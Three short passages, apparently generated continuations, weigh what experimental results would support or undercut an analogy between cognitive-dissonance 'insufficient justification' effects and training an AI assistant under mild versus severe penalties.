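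The strongest evidence against the objector would be that the light penalty left more restraint than the heavy one with nothing stated, at equal compliance and in several different starting models. That would directly contradict the objector's claim that penalty size makes no difference, whether or not anything like self-attribution caused the result. If the heavy penalty left more restraint, the claim would also be wrong, but the case for light penalties would be weaker.

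A gap between mild and severe threats would be evidence against the claim that training has no counterpart to insufficient justification. If the gap disappeared once the two prompts were equally effective before training, one could still argue that no self-attribution was involved. That argument would be much harder to defend if the gap remained, grew with reasoning and changed in line with the edited reasons.

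Defenders of the analogy would lose most of their case if the differences all fell within the agreed margin, provided that the severe threat had been the stronger pressure. Their case would be even weaker if the severe threat left more restraint than the mild one. They could reply that the assistant explains its behaviour to itself without writing the explanation down, which editing traces can't rule out. But they would then have to say what else this hidden explanation predicts, since it would have made no difference to restraint in new tasks, in dissimilar contexts or under retraining.
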